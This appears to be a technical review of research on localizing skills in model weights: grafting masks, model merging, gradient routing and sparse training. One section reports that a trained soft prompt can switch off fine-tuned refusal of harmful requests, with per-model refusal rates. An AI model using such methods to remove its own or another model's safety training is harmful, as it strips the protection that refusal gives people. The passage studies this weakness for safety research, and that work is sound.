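The residual stream can explain this. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the score of the old answer, and layer 10 adds nothing. An edit to layer 10 that adds 5 to the score of a new answer will still change the output, because the new answer's gain outweighs the old answer's score. The edit's success is therefore not evidence of where the old answer came from.

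Likewise, if training only the weights a mask selects can change a learned fact, those weights may have stored it, or they may just be able to override it. A fair comparison would train random sets of the same number of weights with the same settings.

The weights that best erase a fact need not be the ones that store it. Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using controlled experiments where they knew which region of a model contained the target knowledge. Limiting the update to that region did not reliably give a better balance between forgetting the target and preserving other knowledge, and changing other parameters could be just as effective.

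## Can a subset found once be used again on other data, tasks or models?

A subset of weights can be useful elsewhere even if the network could also hold the function in other weights. The same subset might work on new data or a related task, and the subsets for several tasks might work together in one model. Researchers might also copy the selected changes into another model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Two earlier results show reuse on new data. One mask reversed edits that were not used to train it, and a graft from a QNLI model did better on SNLI than the full model did.

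### A mask trained on substitute data

He and colleagues tested whether a mask must be trained on data from its target task. They took three versions of GPT-2 XL that others had fine-tuned for general reasoning, scientific knowledge and truthfulness. They trained the masks on three other datasets with similar purposes, so that the search used no test questions. The fine-tuned models scored 27.3% on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), 47.2% on ARC (science questions) and 48.8% on TruthfulQA. Grafts of 1% of the weights scored 26.4%, 47.5% and 43.6%.

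On average, the grafts kept 95% of the fine-tuned model's MMLU score, but this is weak evidence that they kept the gain from fine-tuning. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the fine-tuned model scored barely higher than that.

### Eight tasks in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa-base model on eight tasks at the same time, using 4,096 examples per class for each task. The tasks involved judging opinions, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one text follows from another, and sorting texts by type. The joint model was about as accurate as models trained on one task each. The researchers then trained a separate graft for each task, starting from an empty mask.

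The eight regions were nearly disjoint. Similar tasks shared somewhat more weights, for example SST-2 and CR (both about reviews) or SNLI and MNLI (both about whether one statement follows from another). If each region contains about 5,000 of 85 million weights, two random regions would share less than one weight on average, so even a small overlap is far above chance. Judging the overlap would require a second mask for each task, trained with a different random seed, because masks for the same task can differ between seeds.

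To find out whether one task's region helps another task, the researchers grafted it and measured the relative gain:

relative gain = (P_graft − P_pretrained) / (P_joint − P_pretrained),

where P is a model's accuracy on the other task. Suppose the pretrained model gets 50% right, the joint model 90% and the graft 78%. The relative gain is then (78 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.7. The measure is unstable for tasks on which training gained little. If accuracy only rose from 80% to 84%, a single point changes the relative gain by 0.25.

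Most regions helped only with their own task and a few closely related ones. Of the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC uses sentences from news articles and QQP uses questions. The region for MRPC also helped with QQP, but the region for QQP did not help with MRPC. The region for QNLI helped with QQP too, presumably because both tasks involve questions.

The joint model had trained on all eight tasks, including QQP, so the weights in the MRPC region already had values that suited QQP too. The result therefore doesn't quite show that a skill can be reused on a new task. A stricter test would leave QQP out of training and then check whether the MRPC region still helped.

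### Combining the regions

If each region carries one skill, grafting several regions together should give a model with several skills. The search trains each mask separately, so it does not optimize for this. Panigrahi and colleagues tested combined grafts on five groups of tasks, grafting every weight that any mask in the group had selected. The combined grafts kept around 70% of the accuracy gains on the tasks in the group and on related tasks, but not on other tasks. Ten gradient steps on the combined region, using the losses of all tasks in the group, raised the share kept to around 80%.

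Joint training probably makes this easier. All the regions take their values from one model, so a weight shared by two regions has the same value in both, and the changes had to work together during training. Merging separately trained models offers neither advantage.

### Learning tasks one after another

When a model learns one task after another, later training often damages what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2. With grafting, they trained only the weights in each task's region that were not already in an earlier task's region. To test the model on a task, they kept the trained weights in that task's region and in the regions of the tasks before it, and reset all other weights to their pretrained values.

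| Training | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| one task after another, all weights | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| one task after another, with grafting | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

Grafting avoided nearly all of the forgetting, but the design guarantees much of this. The model runs without the AG News and SST-2 weights when it answers QNLI questions, so later training cannot affect its QNLI score. Plain sequential training produces one model for all three tasks, whereas grafting produces one for each task, and someone has to know which to use. The more informative result is that about 5,000 new weights per task were enough, even when the regions used for earlier tasks were excluded. This is consistent with the finding that many different small subsets can learn a task.

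### Merging separately trained models

Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one without further training on all the tasks. Task arithmetic, a common method, adds up the weight changes from fine-tuning, multiplies the sum by a factor and adds the result to the pretrained weights. If one task raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the changes cancel. Masks might prevent this by leaving out the changes a task doesn't need.

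He and colleagues call their version Localize-and-Stitch. They train a mask of about 1% for each model and add up only the selected changes:

θ_merged = θ_pretrained + Σ (m_i / c) ⊙ u_i.

Here u_i is the weight update for task i, and c is the number of masks that selected the weight. If two masks select a weight that one task changed by 0.3 and the other by −0.1, the merged change is 0.1. If only the first mask selects it, the merged change is 0.3. A version for models without task data skips the training and selects the 5% of weights that changed most.

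The table shows average scores in percent for RoBERTa-base on 12 language tasks and for CLIP, an image model, on eight sets of photographs and symbols. AdaMerging learns from the unlabelled test inputs how much of each model to use in each layer.

| Method | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|
| separate fine-tuned models | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| separate grafts of 1% | 80.4 | 89.5 |
| merged: plain average of all weights | 56.3 | 65.8 |
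| merged: task arithmetic | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| merged: AdaMerging | 63.7 | 80.1 |
| merged: largest 5% of changes | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| merged: learned masks of 1% | 75.9 | 79.9 |

The learned masks gave the best result on language and nearly the best on images. The second row shows that 0.7 points of the remaining loss on language and 1.0 on images came from leaving out 99% of the changes. The other 4.5 and 9.6 points came from putting the grafts into one model.

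The tasks' regions hardly overlap, so cancelled changes can't explain most of this. Most pairs of language masks had an IoU below 5%, compared with about 0.5% for random masks of this size. Some of that overlap may have little to do with the tasks, since two masks that both selected all of RoBERTa-base's LayerNorm parameters would have an IoU of about 2% from those parameters alone. Only the four tasks about opinions had IoUs above 10%, and their updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction in the weights they shared.

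### Interference without overlap

In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) tested whether overlap between tasks causes the loss of accuracy in merged models. They divided the weights of an image model at random into eight equal parts and let each of eight tasks train only its own part, so no two tasks could change the same weight. Task arithmetic still reduced average accuracy from 89.8% to 68.8%, or 76.6% of the original when averaged over tasks. The loss was about the same with ordinary fine-tuning, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 71.5%, or 77.0% of the original.

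A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose it activates when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 1. Both inputs are 1 and the pretrained weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so the sum is 0.8. Training on task A, which needs the neuron to be active, raises the first weight to 0.8 and the sum to 1.1. Training on task B lowers the second weight to 0.1. In the merged model the sum is 0.9, so the neuron no longer activates for task A, even though the first weight is still 0.8.

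Small masks can help when merging models even if overlap does not matter, because they add fewer of the other tasks' changes. He and colleagues found that merged models for QNLI and MNLI got worse as their masks overlapped more. But larger masks both overlap more and bring in more changes from the other task, so either could explain the result.

### Recovering one task from the sum

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the sum of all updates still contains the individual tasks. Their masks, called TALL-masks, need no training. Let u_t be the update for task t and S the sum of all updates. The mask selects a weight if

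|u_t| ≥ λ · |S − u_t|.

S − u_t is the combined change from all the other tasks, and λ is a factor they tune for each task. To run the model on task t, they add m_t ⊙ S to the pretrained weights.

The rule for λ = 1 comes from choosing the smaller error for each weight. Suppose the task changed a weight by 0.03 and the other tasks changed it by −0.01 in total, so S is 0.02. Keeping S leaves an error of 0.01 and dropping it leaves an error of 0.03, so the mask keeps it. If the other tasks had changed the weight by 0.05 in total, keeping S would leave an error of 0.05, larger than the 0.03 from dropping it, so the mask would drop it.

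With 20 image tasks and the smallest CLIP model tested, the masked sums averaged 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the separate models and 60.6% for task arithmetic. Storing the pretrained model, the sum and 20 masks took 8.2 gigabits instead of 57. Masks that kept the largest 10% of changes reached only 75.3%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information about each task and that interference only hides it. But the masks may supply some of that information themselves, because the rule uses the original update u_t. For λ = 1, it keeps exactly the weights where S lies between 0 and 2u_t. Even a sum of unrelated updates would meet this condition in many places by chance, and the kept entries would all have the same sign as u_t. Applying the rule to a sum that leaves out task t would show how much of the accuracy comes from the mask.

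The same masks can improve an ordinary merged model. Wang and colleagues keep only the weights that at least two tasks' masks select. They call weights that no mask selects "catastrophic" and weights that only one mask selects "selfish", since a selfish weight helps one task and disturbs the others. Removing both kinds raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 74.0% to 78.9% for the largest CLIP model and 20 tasks.

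This seems to contradict the result of He and colleagues, whose merged model consists mostly of weights that only one mask selected. But the two kinds of mask select weights for different reasons. A learned mask selects 1% of the weights, and the changes to those are enough for a task, whereas a TALL-mask selects every weight where one task's change is large compared with the others'. In He and colleagues' comparison, keeping the weights needed by two or more tasks gave 71.5% on the 12 language tasks and 73.7% on the image tasks, lower scores than their learned masks gave.

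### Curvature masks in a larger model

Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned five copies with AdamW: one each for maths, programming, general instructions, precise instructions and recalling knowledge. Each weight gets the score

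s = u² · v,

where u is the change and v is the optimizer's running average of the squared gradient. The idea comes from *Optimal Brain Damage*. Near the end of training, undoing a change raises the loss by roughly half of u² times the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The average v serves as an estimate of the curvature that costs nothing extra. Suppose one weight has u = 2 and v = 1, and another has u = 1 and v = 9. Ranking by size of change would prefer the first, but their scores are 4 and 9, so the curvature mask prefers the second.

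Grafts of 40% of the weights kept the fine-tuned performance in maths, programming and precise instructions, so ordinary AdamW fine-tuning of a large model does make some unnecessary changes. But 40% is 4,000 times the share that was enough for RoBERTa-base, and a learned mask might need far less than 40%. At shares of 1–5%, curvature masks scored 10 to 16 points higher on precise instructions than masks that selected the largest weight changes.

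The researchers compared the 40% masks for maths, programming and precise instructions. In the first layer's query and key matrices, which determine what an attention head attends to, up to 97.8% of the positions were missing from all three. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the maths mask leaves out 99% of the first query matrix, and three masks that each left out 99% at random would all omit 0.99³, or 97.0%, of the positions. The few weights the masks did select came from nearly the same input features, which is stronger evidence. In layers 17 to 31, the masks overlapped heavily in some areas of the matrices that carry and write out a head's information, and hardly at all in others. Mahdavinia and colleagues take this as a sign that some heads are general and others specialize in one skill.

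The score itself could produce much of the overlap. The researchers found that v varied by a factor of about 10,000 within one matrix, but for almost every weight it differed by less than a factor of five between models. Masks based on u² · v will therefore favour the same weights even if the changes have nothing in common. Comparing masks based on u² alone would show how much of the overlap comes from the changes rather than from v.

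The masks helped merging most when combined with an average that gives more influence to changes with high curvature. TIES, another merging method, drops small changes and resolves conflicts between changes in opposite directions.

| Way of merging the five models | Average score |
|---|---|
| plain average | 55.1 |
| TIES | 56.5 |
| curvature masks, then plain average | 56.0 |
| curvature-weighted average without masks | 53.6 |
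| curvature masks and curvature-weighted average | 58.2 |
| no merging: one model trained on all the data | 60.5 |

With plain averaging, the masks added only 0.9 points. The gains also depended on choosing a separate mask size for each model. When all five models used the same size, the full method did no better than plain averaging.

### Moving an ability by channel

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, moved an ability from one model into another. They select channels, each of which is one output of a weight matrix together with the row of weights that computes it. They run both models on the same texts and average the absolute difference in each channel's value. The channels with the largest differences form the mask. The target model's selected rows then move part of the way towards the other model's:

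θ_new = θ_target + λ · m ⊙ (θ_source − θ_target).

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is strong in English and Chinese maths but had lost ability in other areas. Jin and colleagues tried to restore its ability to answer science questions in nine other languages, without harming its maths, by transferring parameters from the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Transferring 4.73% of the parameters with λ = 0.4 raised the average science score from 12.3% to 16.0%, while maths fell from 88.2% to 87.4%. Other merging methods reached at most 13.4% in science. After brief fine-tuning, the science score was 19.2% with a larger transfer and 16.7% with no transfer.

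The source model scored 25.5%, so the first transfer closed about 28% of the gap. The gap probably has little to do with science. The questions come from GPQA, which offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 12% is probably often failing to give a valid answer. The transfer may have restored the ability to give valid answers in Arabic or Thai rather than any scientific reasoning.

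The overlap between masks also suggests that they depend more on language than on subject. For the top 1% of channels, the masks for English maths and English science shared 67.6% of their channels, and those for Arabic maths and Arabic science shared 80.9%. The masks for maths in English and Arabic shared only 25.3%. In models based on LLaMA-2-13B, where all the texts were English, the masks for maths, science and programming shared 82–89%. One reason may be that the masks include the output layer, where each channel stands for one word or part of a word.

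Jin and colleagues also merged three of these LLaMA-2 models. The merged model scored 41.8% on average, compared with 41.6% for task arithmetic. Each mask contained 90% of the channels, so this result provides almost no evidence about localization.

### Learned and computed masks

| Study | How it selects weights | Selected share |
|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | learned, by the loss of the grafted model | about 0.01% |
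| He and colleagues | learned in the same way; without data, the largest changes | 1%; 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | computed from the size of one task's change compared with the others' | tuned for each task |
| Mahdavinia and colleagues | computed from the change and the curvature | 40% in the comparison of masks |
| Jin and colleagues | computed from differences in activations, in whole rows | 4.73% in the science test |

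Only the learned masks come from testing combinations of weights on the task. The computed ones come from scoring each weight or channel separately, which takes much less computing and is practical for large models, but can't detect when two changes only work together. Different criteria also select different channels. In the Qwen models, only 4–6% of the channels in the top 1% by activation difference for English and Arabic were also in the top 1% by weight difference, compared with 1% by chance. So a failed transfer with a computed mask may only mean that the criterion was a poor way to select weights or channels.

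### Why a shared ancestor matters

These methods all assume that a position in one model corresponds to the same position in another. This is generally false for unrelated models, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, suppose an input of 1 reaches two neurons through weights of 2 and 5, and the neurons connect to the output with weights of 1 and −1. The output is 2 − 5 = −3. A second network has the same neurons in reverse order, with incoming weights of 5 and 2 and outgoing weights of −1 and 1. Its output is also −3, and the two networks give the same output for every other input too.

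Fine-tuning the first network raises its first incoming weight by 4, and the output becomes 6 − 5 = 1. Adding 4 to the same position in the second network gives −9 + 2 = −7. The output moves in the wrong direction because the 4 was added to the wrong neuron's weight. For a layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, the number of equivalent orders has over 9,000 digits.

Models that start from the same pretrained weights begin with their neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to give the neurons new roles. The similar curvature in the five Llama models fits this explanation, as does the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which rewriting two layers reduced the overlap between training runs in those layers to chance level.

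A common ancestor may not be enough if the models have since diverged widely. Qwen2.5-Math went through long further pretraining on mathematical data. Its activations typically differed from the general model's by around 1, and by as much as 1,000, while those of the LLaMA-2 models typically differed by around 0.1. Ordinary merging worked for the LLaMA-2 models but restored almost nothing in the Qwen model. Jin and colleagues suggest that the distance between the models explains the poor result on Qwen, though they also mention differences in configuration.

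Much less is known about models without a shared ancestor. Mahdavinia and colleagues cite Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders the neurons of one network to match those of another, separately trained network. Averaging the two can then work, so some of the mismatch is only in the order of the neurons. But two networks may also divide a computation among their neurons differently, and then no reordering makes them match. If they have different numbers of neurons, many positions have no counterpart. Jin and colleagues tested only models with the same pretrained ancestor, and the other four studies also grafted or merged models that shared one.

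One could test whether a mask carries over to a separately trained network by training two networks of the same design from different random starts, matching their neurons, and reordering a graft (the selected weight changes) from the first to fit the second. If the reordered graft gave the second network the skill, but the original graft and a random control of the same size did not, the selected changes would reflect something both networks share.

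## Can training be arranged so that a skill sits in few weights?

A search after training can fail because there is no compact subset to find. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't favor one, since a thousand tiny changes can lower the loss as much as one large change. Some researchers therefore change the training so that a skill ends up in few weights or in weights they have chosen. A simple example is the L1 penalty that restored sparse grafts in RoBERTa-base. With such training, building a mechanism is no longer an error, but a compact result may apply only to models trained this way.

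### Compressing a fine-tuned behaviour

*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that has already learned a behaviour through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As in grafting, a mask m selects part of the weight update u. Panigrahi and colleagues kept u fixed while searching for the mask, whereas Lin and colleagues train m and u together. For example, suppose fine-tuning raised two weights by 0.5 each, both receive an input of 1, and the behaviour needs a total increase in output of at least 0.9. With a fixed update, the mask has to select both weights, but if the update can change, training can increase the first weight by 0.9 and the mask can drop the second.

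Training makes the mask as small as possible while keeping the task loss below a limit. The researchers set this limit after a few hundred steps, at 1 + r times the loss at that point. If the loss is 0.20 and r is 0.3, the limit is 0.26. The penalty on the mask increases while the loss is below the limit and decreases while it is above. The researchers therefore choose r, the relative increase in loss they will tolerate, rather than a fixed penalty strength.

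### Gates for rows and columns

The mask has no separate entry for each weight. Each row of a matrix has a gate r and each column has a gate c, both either 0 or 1, and the mask value of a weight is their product:

m_jk = r_j · c_k.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 gates instead of 16.8 million mask logits. Some matrices also share gates. For example, the query, key and value matrices in a layer use the same input gates.

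The saving makes selection less precise, because gates act on whole rows and columns and cannot isolate scattered weights like those in the RoBERTa-base grafts. Suppose a behaviour needs only two changes, one in row 1 and column 1 and the other in row 2 and column 2. Selecting both requires opening all four gates, which also selects the weights at row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1. For a hundred changes, each in its own row and column, the gates would select 100 × 100, or 10,000, weights. The gates do identify the channels (single inputs and outputs of a matrix) through which the behaviour has to pass.

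Lin and colleagues tested three behaviours: answering "I don't know" to every instruction, refusing harmful requests, and writing in the style of Shakespeare. They report sparsity, which corresponds to these selected shares:

| Model | Fixed answer | Refusal | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22% | 26% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27% | 19% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 41% | 50% |
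| Vicuna-7B | 62% | 16% | 70% |

If these figures count gates, the share of weights selected is smaller, because the mask selects a weight only when its row gate and column gate are both open. With 19% of the rows and 19% of the columns open, the mask would select about 3.6% of the weights.

The compressed models gave the fixed answer to at least 97.5% of instructions, but they retained style less well. Ordinary fine-tuning reached style scores of only 0.79 to 1.75 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the compressed models kept 28% to 66% of the gain over the original model.

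Lin and colleagues take the large shares for Shakespeare as a sign that style is spread more widely than the other behaviours. However, they let the task loss rise by up to 30% for the fixed answer but only 1% for Shakespeare, and a stricter limit leads to a larger mask. The fairest comparison is on Qwen3-0.6B, where the limit was 1% for both refusal and style, and style still needed more than twice the share that refusal did.

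### Switching the behaviour off

Setting the whole mask to zero restores the original model, so the selected changes are necessary, as a group, for whatever fine-tuning added. This does not show that each selected change is needed, because zeroing a mask that selects every change also restores the original model.

The researchers also switched the behaviours off without touching the weights. They placed 20 trained vectors, known as a soft prompt, in front of the user's text. Training adjusted these vectors until the activations in the selected output channels, and the model's predictions, came close to those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused:

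| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Compressed | Compressed, with soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.0 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 69.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 76.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 74.5 |

The reversal was nearly complete in Vicuna but far from complete in Mistral. The fixed answer and the Shakespearean style almost disappeared in all four models. But the soft prompt meant to remove the style also lowered the DeepSeek model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, from 55.4% to 37.4%.

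Lin and colleagues also trained soft prompts for ordinary fine-tuned models, to test whether the compact structure made reversal easier. In all six comparisons, the compressed model ended up closer to the original. For refusal in Vicuna, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.014 with compression and at least 0.293 without it. They attribute the difference to the compact structure.

Another explanation is that a compressed model has less to reverse, because the mask has already discarded many of the changes from fine-tuning. Mistral's MMLU score, for example, fell from 59.8% to 50.1% after fine-tuning for refusal and rose to 57.0% with compression.

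The researchers also trained a mask for the DeepSeek model while keeping the weight update fixed. This mask selected 72%, compared with 19% when the mask and update were trained together. With the soft prompt, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.254, slightly lower than the jointly trained model's 0.305, but its refusal rate was higher (64.0% compared with 56.5%). Closing randomly chosen gates, or shrinking the whole update, would show whether the location of the remaining changes matters.

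If compression makes a behaviour easier to reverse, compression is a drawback for safety training. Lin and colleagues point out that a compact refusal mechanism leaves attackers fewer weights to alter, and they suggest leaving such changes spread across many weights.

### Assigning weights before training

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose where a skill will sit before the model learns it. During training, they block some of the gradients from selected data so that this data can update only the assigned part of the network. Suppose neurons A and B both contribute to a prediction about a virus. If the researchers block the gradient through A, the example updates only the weights leading into B, though A still contributes to the prediction. After training, they delete B, hoping to remove the model's knowledge about viruses.

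In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the damage was not at first specific to virology. They then trained the model briefly on general text and afterwards on two virology documents, which left the loss 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text. The increase on virology text was almost the same when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

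Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It blocks the gradients of the weights themselves instead of those passing through the activations, which disturbs learning less. It treats text in three ways:

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| labelled as the target subject | all | assigned weights only |
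| labelled as other | all except the assigned weights | all except the assigned weights |
| unlabelled | all | all |

The second row matters because it trains the rest of the network to work without the assigned weights.

### Spanish stories and Wikipedia's biology

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They assigned Spanish to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, and later set those weights to zero.

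The alternative is data filtering, which leaves the Spanish stories out of training. Filtering works very well with perfect labels, but the whole network learns from any Spanish story the filter misses. The researchers therefore tested their method with some of the Spanish text unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model after removal was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so only about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked into the other weights. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% unlabelled, and was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

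Cloud and colleagues attribute this tolerance to absorption. Labelled examples first make the assigned weights good at the target subject. These weights then also help predict unlabelled examples, leaving less error for other weights to correct. For example, if an answer needs a score of 1 and the assigned weights already supply 0.9, only 0.1 is left to learn. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for the other weights is a tenth of what it would be if the assigned weights supplied nothing. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the assigned weights.

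The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Automatic topic labels marked 3.7% of the text as biology, but articles on other topics also contain some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on other subjects, Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5–6% of the training compute.

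The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. RMU is a method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations of unwanted text.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
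| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and relearning took roughly two thirds as many. This suggests that most of the knowledge was missing, whereas with RMU it seems to have been only blocked. However, part of the resistance to relearning may come from the model's weaker general ability. The researchers also compared it with a weakly filtered model, which they had stopped training early so that both were equally good at other subjects. The two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

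### Larger models with separate modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small block of neurons for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching blocks on or off gives several versions of one model, whereas filtering requires a separate training run for each.

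The remaining knowledge was measured as the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. With half of the training data unlabelled, models with 800 million parameters had the same loss on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. These percentages look high because training on general text already gives a model much of what it needs to predict specialist text.

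With complete labels, a simpler method worked about as well. The researchers trained a model without the four subjects, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. Keeping a skill in separate weights therefore doesn't require routing gradients, but routing tolerated missing labels, and several blocks worked together better than several adapters did. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation lasts through later training, such as training to follow instructions.

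### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers on Python code without assigning weights to any particular skill. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share they keep falls during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

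The researchers tested 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask over neurons and channels to find the smallest circuit that could do it. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on code. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing it severely damaged performance.

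Each edge in these circuits is a single non-zero weight. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. In the complete model, it did. This result supports their account of the mechanism better than the circuit's small size does, because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task.

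*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger without adding non-zero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

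### What each method requires

| Method | Needed in advance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| compression after fine-tuning | a behaviour and examples of it | a second round of fine-tuning and some loss of the behaviour |
| Selective Gradient Masking | a subject, the weights assigned to it and labels for some of the text | training from scratch, with 5–6% more compute |
| weight-sparse training | the share of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

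Methods like gradient routing require researchers to choose which skills to localize before training, and only weight-sparse training lets them choose afterwards. *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, a blog post by guydar, proposes removing this requirement by having texts with similar meanings update overlapping sets of weights. Researchers could then look up the set for any behaviour after training. The idea is untested.

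The most informative result on compression in ordinary models comes from masking a fixed weight update. For refusal, the mask had to keep 72% of the update, so the compact version came largely from the additional training. Ordinary fine-tuning could still have produced a small, scattered set of weight changes, which this method cannot isolate because its gates select whole rows and columns. Selective Gradient Masking shows that a transformer can learn biology mostly in assigned weights, but it does not show where the transformer would have stored biology otherwise.

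Weight-sparse transformers provide some direct evidence about ordinary models, since ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes as the sparse ones with brackets in long lists. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. They changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both signals by hand. Because the bridges match activations and not weights, even a perfect match would not identify the weights that produce the signal in the ordinary model.
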